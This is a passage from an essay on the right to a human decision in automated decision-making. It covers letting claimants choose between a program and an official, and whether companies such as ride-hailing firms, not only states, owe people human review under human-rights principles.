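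It is safer to let the fruit picker choose whether an official or a program considers waiving her debt. She should know what the program can take into account, and be able to change her mind before it decides. The choice also helps to reconcile two rights proposed in Shany's white paper, a right of access to AI systems and a right to a human decision. Claimants can use whichever right they prefer, whereas a ban on the program would sacrifice the right of access to the right to a human decision.

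### Do companies owe it too?

In international law, human rights mainly bind states. As moral rights, they also bind private individuals, since a man who kills his neighbour violates her right to life whether or not he works for the government. If people have a human right to have a person make certain decisions, a company could violate it too.

The law has been moving slowly in this direction. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, adopted in 2011, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. Efforts to turn this into a binding treaty have so far failed. Shany thinks relying on states alone is a weakness in digital matters, because technology companies work across borders and may not depend much on any one government. In his white paper, he says private actors should respect human rights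 whenever possible, but he largely postpones the question of binding them directly.

Whether a company owes anyone a human decision depends on what it decides. The translator's bank isn't using force against her, and an explanation and somewhere else to apply would usually be enough. It is more serious when a ride-hailing company closes a driver's account for fraud. He loses his whole income, and the company has accused him of dishonesty, perhaps because he took a long detour to avoid a flood. If no other company operates in his town, he can't go elsewhere. Someone at the company should consider his story before it ends his job, for many of the same reasons that someone should consider the fruit picker's before the agency demands its money.

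Unlike a court, the company can't imprison the driver. But the state has a duty here in addition to the company's own. It can require the company to have a person review the accusation, and give the driver somewhere to complain if the company refuses. The state also keeps its duty when it hires a company to make decisions for it. If a ministry bought its sentencing program from a software firm, the firm would owe the ministry an honest account of how the program worked, but the burglar's claim to a judge, if he had one, would still be against the state that locked him up.
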